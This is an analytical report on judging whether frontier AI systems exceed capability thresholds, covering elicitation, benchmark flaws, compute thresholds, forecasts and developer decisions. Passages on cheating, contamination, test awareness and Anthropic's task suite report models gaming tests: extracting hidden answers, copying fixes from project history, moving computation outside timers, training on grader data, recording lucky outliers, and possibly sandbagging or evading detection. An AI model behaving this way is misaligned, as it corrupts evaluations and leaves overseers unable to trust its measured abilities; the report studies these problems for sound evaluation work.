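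Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a score from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did so. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large advance. An analyst who put 99.9% and 7.8% in the same column of a score matrix would credit the model with an improvement that partly came from the harness.

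The Standard harness is better for comparing developers. The Provider Adapter is closer to what a capable user could get out of Astra, which matters more for a threshold about misuse. If the threshold were a score of 80%, Astra would have been below it on one harness and above it on the other.

### When failure counts as evidence of safety

Weak elicitation is most misleading in a rule-out evaluation, a test in which a system's failure shows that it lacks an ability the threshold requires. Passing doesn't show that the system has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes several such tests for AI research. In one, a model has to speed up a kernel (a small program that does heavy calculation on a chip) as much as possible. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours.

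Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold, which is below both marks, and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, which is above both. The standard-scaffold result was worse than that of the older Opus 4.5 (252-fold), while the experimental-scaffold result was better than the newer Mythos Preview's result with the standard scaffold (399-fold). These are best results, not averages, so luck may explain part of the differences. But a developer that had run only the standard scaffold might have ruled out an ability the model had.

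Errors in the testing software can have the same effect. Anthropic found a bug that limited models to 200,000 tokens of working memory even when they could handle a million, and it reran the tests on Opus 4.6. By then the suite was no longer useful for ruling anything out, because recent models passed almost all of it.

### How much better elicitation adds

McFadyen and colleagues carried out one of the broadest studies of computing budgets. Their main experiment ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual. The software summarized earlier work when a conversation grew too long, and a model could submit up to 999 answers to a task. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right.

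Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of command-line work kept rising as budgets grew well beyond the usual size. Newer models generally scored higher with large budgets because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget may understate the abilities of the best models by more with each generation, which would make progress look slower than it is.

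Some of these gains depend on feedback that a real user might not have. A hacker can often see immediately whether an attack has worked, whereas someone following a biological protocol may learn little from a failed step. But the team used simple, general methods and regards its results as a lower bound on what such methods can bring out.

A score also depends on how many attempts a system gets. Epoch AI's cyber index combines benchmarks that count a single attempt with others that count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds. A system with a 20% chance of success per attempt would score 20% with one attempt and 93% with 12 independent attempts. This does little harm when every system on a benchmark gets the same number of attempts, because the benchmark's estimated difficulty adjusts, but it makes scores misleading when systems get different numbers.

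*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using a benchmark of assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder of two levels, the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 percentage points if runs spoiled by a software fault are excluded, and by 14 if they count as failures. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this.

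The comparison is limited because the simplest scaffold used different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the gap, and because Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning to limit costs. But Starace also cites supporting evidence from Pimpale and colleagues, who reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. If that benchmark had the slope Epoch gives ARC-AGI, the difference would correspond to about 6 ECI points.

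More effort doesn't always produce a higher score. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), GPT-5 scored 2.36 points lower on 1,317 problems with an elaborate prompt that had helped GPT-4o than with a simple instruction to reason step by step. Testers therefore have to try several approaches on each new model, because the one that worked best on the last model may lower the new model's score.

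Elicitation seems to affect how systems rank less than it affects whether they appear to exceed a threshold. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which the order of the systems stayed stable while their scores became harder to predict. If weak elicitation lowers every system's score by about the same amount, the top system still ranks first, but a system that should be above a fixed threshold may appear to be below it.

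Evaluations published in academic papers can also understate what the best systems could do at the time, because of weak elicitation, limited access or slow publication. *Frontier Lag* (2026) measures this gap in an audit of 4,766 papers. Starace gives its main result as a median shortfall of 10.85 ECI points, or roughly nine months of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year.

### Refusals and answers from another model

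Anthropic's filters checked every prompt to Claude Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts instead. Developers using the API received a refusal and could retry the prompt on Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports how testers dealt with this.

Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5. One included the answers Opus 4.8 gave after a refusal, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied 37.6 points of the higher GPQA Diamond score, or about 40% of the correct answers.

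Neither figure measures what Fable 5 can do. Its true score is 55.56% if it would have got every blocked question wrong, and somewhere between 93% and 100% if it would have got them all right. A score near the upper end is much more likely, given how well the model did elsewhere, but this test doesn't establish that.

Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its index, and it reported a score that included both models' work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The switch to Opus 4.8 could happen halfway through a task, and the software recorded it in a separate log instead of in the answer, so a tester who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

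Counting refusals as failures makes sense for measuring what the public can get from a model, though the result can change whenever the developer adjusts its filters. A capability threshold usually concerns the underlying model, since filters can fail and thieves could run a stolen copy without them. To test the underlying model, evaluators need access without filters, which CAISI had for some closed models.

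### How to score a model that cheats

Cheating on a test means exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model tested with the same scaffold. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways. The last column below gives the chance that the horizon exceeds 16 hours if we take each estimate at face value and assume errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale.

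| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Chance above 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 25% to 30% |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | about 96% |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given | close to 100% |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most at this level.

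METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this rule put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the other two rules would put it far ahead. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

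*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) examined runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks drawn from real projects. In 63% of its successes, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. Hyrax (2026) reports that the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the testers blocked access to the project history and restricted access to the internet.

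If Opus 4.8 had been unable to solve any of the tasks whose fixes it looked up, its score would have fallen to about 32%. So it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking anything up, although it may have remembered some of the fixes from training. Counting every lookup as a failure would have understated its score under the stricter rules by about 41 points, while counting them all as successes overstated it by 14. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own competing model, so it would be valuable for someone independent to repeat the test.

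Comparing a system's scores across many benchmarks can help expose cheating. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model in training whose score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Its scores on the other benchmarks showed no such jump, which made the developers suspicious. They found that the model had been taking solutions from the project history stored with each task. A single outlying score can also mean a system has a real specialty, so someone still has to read the transcripts to find the cause.

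### Faulty questions and remembered answers

In February 2026, OpenAI engineers audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because OpenAI's o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. For example, some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a specific function name that did not appear in the problem.

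The 59.4% applies only to the problems that models found hard, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could solve those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, even if the 362 problems outside the hard group had no flaws. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the approaching ceiling may have caused part of that slowdown.

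The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test questions or answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it used knowledge of the software's release notes to supply a detail that the problem had left out. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them reproduced the original fix or exact wording from at least some problems. A model that remembers the answer to a flawed question can therefore outscore one that reasons well but has not seen the answer.

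OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review supervised by researchers identified 200 broken tasks, while software engineers identified 249. A separate audit in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

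If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. The best score had reached 80.3%, so models must be passing some of the broken tasks. One reason is that the tests for some tasks checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found this flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models probably passed some of the others by remembering or looking up solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from project histories.

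An analyst can't correct for all this by raising every score in proportion to the share of broken tasks. That adjustment is right for questions that nobody can answer, but not for those that are too easy to pass. It would also raise the 80.3% score above 100%.

### Systems that recognize a test

A model that realizes it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation it was in. Anthropic looked for such awareness in Mythos Preview's internal activity as well as its words, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic also examined whether the model was deliberately underperforming (sandbagging) on tests of dangerous capabilities.

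A model that recognizes a test might raise its score by trying harder or looking for weaknesses in the marking, or it might lower its score by sandbagging. The results alone might not reveal sandbagging, since a system that underperforms equally on every question looks just like a weaker system. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had the same difficulty in their experiment when models changed their behavior on every question. One possible check is to train the model further to bring out its full ability, but outside evaluators can seldom do this with a closed model.

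METR warns that fewer signs of bad behavior in a future model could be concerning, because the model may have learned to avoid detection. An unexpectedly low score on a dangerous task could raise the same concern, although weak elicitation is usually a simpler explanation.

### The effect on an exceedance probability

Suppose a system has a measured ECI of 156, with a standard error of 2 points, and the threshold is 160. The threshold is two standard errors above the estimate, so the probability that the system exceeds the threshold is about 2%.

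Now suppose that better elicitation would add 3 points, give or take 2. The best estimate rises to 159. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} = 2.8$$

The threshold is now only 0.35 standard deviations above the estimate, and the probability that the system exceeds it is about 36%. The three-point allowance is small compared with the gains that Pimpale and colleagues found on a single benchmark. But it may be too large for a system with many well-run tests, since Epoch already keeps the best result from several settings.

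Contamination and undetected cheating raise a score above what the system's ability alone would produce, so they require a correction in the other direction. If an analyst subtracts 3 points for them, again give or take 2, the estimate returns to 156, but the probability stays above 2% because both corrections are uncertain.

| What the analyst allows for | Best estimate | Standard deviation | Chance above 160 |
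|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 156 | 2.0 | 2% |
| Random error and better elicitation | 159 | 2.8 | 36% |
| Random error, better elicitation and contamination | 156 | 3.5 | 12% |
| Random error only, four times as many scores | 156 | 1.0 | 0.003% |
| Random error and better elicitation, four times as many scores | 159 | 2.2 | 33% |

The last two rows show the effect of quadrupling the number of scores, assuming that this halves the random error. An analyst who ignores elicitation would then become almost certain that the system is below the threshold. With the allowance for elicitation, the probability only falls from 36% to 33%. If testers used the same weak scaffold to obtain all the new scores, those scores would all be too low for the same reason. Extra scores from leaked benchmarks would likewise tend to be too high.

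Retesting a few similar systems under better conditions could change the exceedance probability much more. If those tests showed that better elicitation adds 1 point, give or take half a point, it would fall from 36% to about 7%. If they showed a gain of 5 points with the same margin, it would rise to about 69%.

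## Estimates for systems without published evaluations

Corrections for elicitation or contamination require a measured score. Without one, outsiders can still estimate a system's capabilities from how much computing power was used to train it, how long other developers have taken to reach a given level, and how fast its developer's earlier models improved. Each of these gives a much rougher estimate than a set of benchmark scores.

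### Why laws use training compute

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train a model. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, add that it rises with capability and is easier to quantify than other inputs to AI development.

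The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and that the EU's AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and issue fines. The US federal government had a reporting rule for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, but *Beyond Training* (2026) lists it as revoked.

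The EU can also designate models below its compute threshold as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model, although its training took only about $10^{24}$ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no established technical way to verify reported compute independently, so regulators mostly have to trust the figures they receive.

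### From compute to capability

Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $F$ is the training compute, $k$ is the gain from increasing it, and $b$ reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of $k$ comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models in the same family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168 on the original scale, which converts to about 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute.

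Better algorithms raise $b$. Among frontier models it rose by about 0.297 a year, or 7 ECI points, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Estimates of the yearly fall range from a factor of 1, meaning no fall, to a factor of 50. Much of the disagreement comes from $k$. The LLaMA 3.1 models gave a low value, which attributes less of the observed progress to compute and more to algorithms, and implies a 20-fold fall each year. The two older families imply a four- or fivefold fall. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

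The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that originally took $10^{25}$ FLOP.

| Years later | No fall | Sixfold fall each year | Fiftyfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{25}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ | $2 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 2 | $10^{25}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ | $4 \times 10^{21}$ |

For a fixed ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, a fixed compute threshold becomes too high over time, because models well below it can acquire the ability. But according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. By that definition, the threshold becomes too low, because the most advanced models keep moving further above it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation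 to raise it to $10^{26}$ FLOP, which would fit the Act's definition better but miss even more models with a fixed dangerous ability.

### Estimating one system from its compute

Suppose a developer's last tested model has an ECI of 140, and a year later the developer trains an untested model with ten times the compute. The central estimate for the new model is 140 + 9 + 7 = 156. Using any one LLaMA family alone gives 156 or 157, because a family that implies a smaller gain from compute implies a larger one from algorithms.

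If the new model used the same compute as the old one, these errors no longer cancel. The three families give estimates from 146 to 150, and their 95% intervals together run from 141 to 152. Compute is therefore most informative about developers who scale up at the usual pace, and much less informative about those who get more out of the same hardware.

Estimating capability from training compute can also fail badly for models built in an unusual way. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from another model's output and so benefit from compute that isn't counted in their own total. *Beyond Training* argues that a capability requiring $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only $10^{24}$ in one that reasons at length or tries many answers.

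Outsiders often don't know a system's training compute either. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI may estimate it from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, equivalent to about 3 ECI points. In a check on models with known compute, the estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, above the EU's compute threshold, but the true figure was $7.9 \times 10^{24}$, below it. This method can't be used for a system without scores, and using its estimate as further evidence of a scored system's capability would count the same scores twice.

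### How many models exceed a compute line

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed a compute threshold. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts with 90% intervals.

| End of year | Models above $10^{25}$ FLOP | Models above $10^{26}$ FLOP |
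|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by mid-2025, very close to midway between Kumar and Manning's forecasts for the ends of 2024 and 2025. But this was an easy test, because they already knew of about 30 such models when they published in April 2025. Epoch's list also stops at mid-2025, so it can't be used to test the later forecasts.

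Even the count of 33 is uncertain. Epoch considers only nine of the compute estimates high-precision, and eight of the models have no numerical estimate. Epoch also could not rule out another 22 models, so if all 33 listed models belonged there, the true number could have been as high as 55. The two models with estimates above $10^{26}$ FLOP were Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. That estimate is reasonably close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts use the same Epoch database of notable models, so a gap in that database would affect both.

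Epoch's central projection also assumes that the number of notable models grows by 18% a year. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that releases fell in 2025 in every major region, with 50 from the US, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The fall may shrink as Epoch adds late entries, and a smaller total could still include more very large models. The reported fall is therefore a reason to give the lower scenarios more weight, but not to reject the central one.

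Governments could keep these counts from growing steadily by setting the threshold relative to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models to come within a factor of ten of the largest each year from 2025 to 2028. A relative threshold would keep the workload stable, but it would stop covering models with a given dangerous ability once the largest model was far enough ahead of them.

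### Dating a crossing from the lag

Once a closed model has crossed a threshold, an analyst can use past lags between closed and open-weight models to estimate when an open-weight model will follow. The analyst can measure those lags from Epoch AI's September table by finding, for each open-weight model, the first closed model that scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag in months |
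|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 |

The figure for V4 Pro agrees with CAISI's estimate of about eight months, but each lag has a wide margin of error. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put the model 7.1 months behind at the low end and 2.8 months behind at the high end.

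Adding these lags to GPT-6 Astra's release date of September 3, 2026, gives five dates for an equally capable open-weight model, ranging from early October 2026 to late May 2027, with three of them between mid-January and early April. For narrow hacking skills, the UK institute's lag of four to seven months gives a range from early January to early April 2027. If every date in that range were equally likely, the chance that an open-weight model had matched Astra's hacking skills would be zero at the end of 2026 and about one in three by early February. R1's lag was one month, so an estimate should also assign some probability to dates before January.

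This method assumes that the conditions that produced past lags will continue. If closed developers pause, open-weight models can catch up without speeding up. If open-weight developers learn partly from the output of closed models, a closed model that few people can use may take longer to match. A developer may also match a closed model and decide not to publish the weights, in which case the capability exists but the predicted release never happens. The lag is an average over many skills, so it can be badly wrong for a threshold that depends on one of them.

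### Projecting a developer's trend

When a developer's last measured model is several months old, an analyst can extend the trend. If that model had an ECI of 156 six months ago and the frontier gains 14 points a year, the central guess for today is 163.

OpenAI was in almost exactly this position in 2026. Its GPT-5.3 Codex, released on February 5, has a value of 156.2, which projects to 163.2 for August 5. On that date, OpenAI's best released model was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7.

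Epoch's table contains enough cases to estimate the usual error of this projection. Between September 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released 22 models that were their developer's best at the time. Adding 7 points to each model's score projects the score of that developer's best released model six months later. The actual score ranged from 5.8 points below the projection to 3.7 points above it. It was below the projection in 14 of the 22 cases and averaged 1.3 points below it across all 22.

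Applying those errors to the guess of 163 gives a range of about 157 to 167. This range may be too narrow, because the 22 cases overlap in time and so contain less information than 22 separate tests would, and because the figure of 14 points a year comes from the same period as the cases.

Much of the error comes from the timing of releases. The projection from OpenAI's o3-pro, released on June 10, 2025, is 154.5 for December 10. OpenAI's best released model was still at 150.3 that day, but GPT-5.2 Pro came out the next day at 155.1. Release timing also helps explain why the projections tend to be too high. Each one starts on the day a developer releases a new best model, and six months later the developer may be about to release a better one.

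A projection for the whole frontier does not depend on one developer's schedule. Epoch's trend, based on data from September 1, 2026, gave 165.3 for a record-setting model released on September 3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra, released that day, scored 166. For December 3, the trend gives 168.8, with an interval from 165.2 to 175.0. The intervals cover error in the trend line and the usual scatter of record-setting models around it.

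The interval doesn't allow for a break in the trend. At the end of February 2025, Epoch's trend line stood at 135.6 for older kinds of model and 143.8 for reasoning models. An analyst still extending the older line would have estimated scores about 8 points too low, which is more than half a year of progress at the new pace.

It is also unclear whether a straight line is the right shape for the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by how well they predicted later results, mainly over six months. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best on three of the four measures, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well. Those three measures rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have trained their models heavily. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks,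 showed no acceleration. A trend of 14 points a year may therefore be a poor guide to a threshold for biological weapons.

### The gap between internal and released models

Developers have a model before they release it, so their best internal system is usually ahead of their best public one. OpenAI published the first scores for o3 in December 2024 and released the model on April 16, 2025. Until that release, OpenAI's best public model was o1, which Epoch scores 4.4 points below o3. If the December version was about as capable as the released one, outsiders who looked only at public models underestimated OpenAI's capability by that amount for almost four months.

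Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the public did not get Claude Fable 5 until June 9. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, restrictions on access used to be mostly commercial, but this one was meant to limit misuse. The gap between restricted and public release may therefore be longest for the models most likely to have crossed a misuse threshold.

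At 14 points a year, a gap of two to four months corresponds to about 2 to 5 points. Adding this to the projection of 163 gives an estimate of about 165 to 168 for the developer's best internal model. If the threshold is 165, that model is more likely than not to exceed it. The best released model has roughly a one-in-seven chance of exceeding it, since 3 of the 22 models in the earlier comparison scored at least 2 points above their projections.

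Two cases are too few to establish a typical gap, and both ended with a public release. The successor to Astra that OpenAI shelved has no release date, so analysts know only that its gap is still growing. Epoch acknowledges that its model counts omit systems that developers never reveal, although it thinks the largest models of any period will probably become public. *Beyond Training* points to exemptions for internal use in the AI Act, so the law may not require developers to disclose the systems that Epoch misses.

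### How well forecasters have done

People can combine all these indicators with their own knowledge of the field. In its 2025 survey, the forecasting project AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. It recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

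| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right, which is impressive given how far the scores moved. The FrontierMath result looks less remarkable because the announcement of o3 had already raised the best score to 24%. Forecasters who expected very advanced AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

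The largest miss was on hacking, where the forecasters expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47. Some had thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because those scores would attract scrutiny. That guess was reasonable but wrong, and it lowered the forecast.

The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, possibly because the test limits how high a model can fairly score. OpenAI's later audit implies that this limit is not much above 84%, so a model probably could not have reached the forecast 88% without remembering answers. The same limit may explain why Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for early 2026 was also too high.

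Missing evaluations also affect how forecasts are scored. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them. A higher score would turn an accurate forecast into an underestimate.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels during 2025, which is much closer to asking whether a system would cross a capability threshold. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rises happened, and a fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

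One way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect:

$$\frac{(1-0.60)^2 + (1-0.65)^2 + (1-0.30)^2}{3} = 0.26$$

A forecaster who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to show that forecasters do no better than chance on questions about thresholds, but the survey gives no evidence that their skill at predicting benchmark scores carries over to such questions.

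The forecasters' most serious error was in biology. Many of them doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people without expertise, and Epoch cites a separate study in which biology experts and forecasters with strong records made the same mistake. Unlike for software or mathematics, the forecasters had no long series of scores to extend, and they also had to predict how OpenAI would judge its own evidence.

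## Developers' own decisions about thresholds

OpenAI's risk levels were hard to forecast partly because the company decides when a model has reached one. Developers have evidence that outsiders lack, such as results from tests without safeguards, scores for unreleased models, and reports from staff who use a model every day. They also have a stake in the decision, because finding that a model has crossed a threshold can commit them to expensive safeguards or a delayed release. We can treat each published decision as a case report and ask what evidence the developer had, what it concluded, and how much of this anyone else could check.

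### Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, a model crossed the threshold if it could either replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress by automating research, for example by doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, and it wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop.

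Only acceleration caused by AI counts towards the second condition, but extra staff or chips could also speed up progress. If the overall pace of progress hasn't risen, Anthropic considers itself reasonably sure that AI isn't accelerating it. If the pace has risen, the company has to find out why.

The first half of that reasoning doesn't necessarily hold. If the easy discoveries have run out and progress without AI would have fallen to 60% of its old pace, AI that doubled this would bring progress to 120% of the old pace. On a noisy index, that might be hard to distinguish from no acceleration.

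### Tests that no longer ruled anything out

Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to rule out that a model exceeded a capability threshold. Here are four of the tasks, with scores that Anthropic equates to hours of skilled human work.

| Task | Mark | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting time series (error, lower is better) | below 5.3 = 40 hours | 5.8 | 4.55 |
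| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 90% = 40 hours | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | over 4× = 4 to 8 hours | 34× | 52× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | over 12 = 4 hours | 21.0 | 30.9 |

Mythos Preview passed all the 4-hour and 8-hour marks and two of the three 40-hour marks, missing only the compiler mark. The two 40-hour passes include the kernel task, on which a change of scaffold had more than doubled Opus 4.6's result. Anthropic did not use any of these results in its decision.

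The value of a rule-out test depends on how often models below the threshold fail it. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% probability that a model is above the threshold, and that 99% of models above it would pass the test. If only 30% of models below it would pass, a failure lowers the probability to about 0.2% and a pass raises it to 27%. Once 99% of models below the threshold also pass, the probability stays at 10% whether the model passes or fails.

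Mythos Preview also cheated in two new ways. In the language-model task, it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the runs its checks flagged, and people reviewed every top score.

### The survey and the officer's judgment

Anthropic also surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview's strengths and limits. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so this time.

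If the 18 respondents were a random sample of staff, one positive answer would be consistent with anywhere from 0.1% to 27% of staff holding that view. The survey question also differs from the threshold, because a model could double the pace of research without being able to do every part of a junior researcher's job.

METR (2026) had similar complaints about the survey in Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen more than the published report when it made this judgment. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists non-public evidence that Anthropic had shared, including results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

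Anthropic based its April decision mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who makes these determinations. From conversations with staff and observation of their work, the officer concluded that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. Anthropic published three of the model's failures as illustrations, including one in which it reran the same code about 160 times in search of a lucky speed measurement and recorded an outlier as a new best.

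Such examples make the judgment easier to understand, but Anthropic picked them from internal reports of problems, so they don't show how often the model fails. In a more favorable outside test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights on an unpublished machine-learning problem, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week for the same work, but noted that the problem was unusually well defined and easy to check.

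### The private index and the slope ratio

With its task suite saturated, Anthropic turned to the rate of progress. It built a private version of the public ECI, which it calls the Anthropic ECI (AECI), from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. It then fitted two straight lines to the scores of the Anthropic models that had set a company record, one line before a chosen breakpoint and one after it, and divided their slopes:

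$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{points gained per year after the breakpoint}}{\text{points gained per year before it}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means the pace of progress has doubled. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of about 4.3.

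The ratios differ so much because a later breakpoint spreads the same jump over less time. Suppose the old trend is 15 points a year and the newest model scores 6 points above it. If the second line starts on the old trend, the ratio is 1 plus those 6 points divided by the gain the old trend would have produced after the breakpoint.

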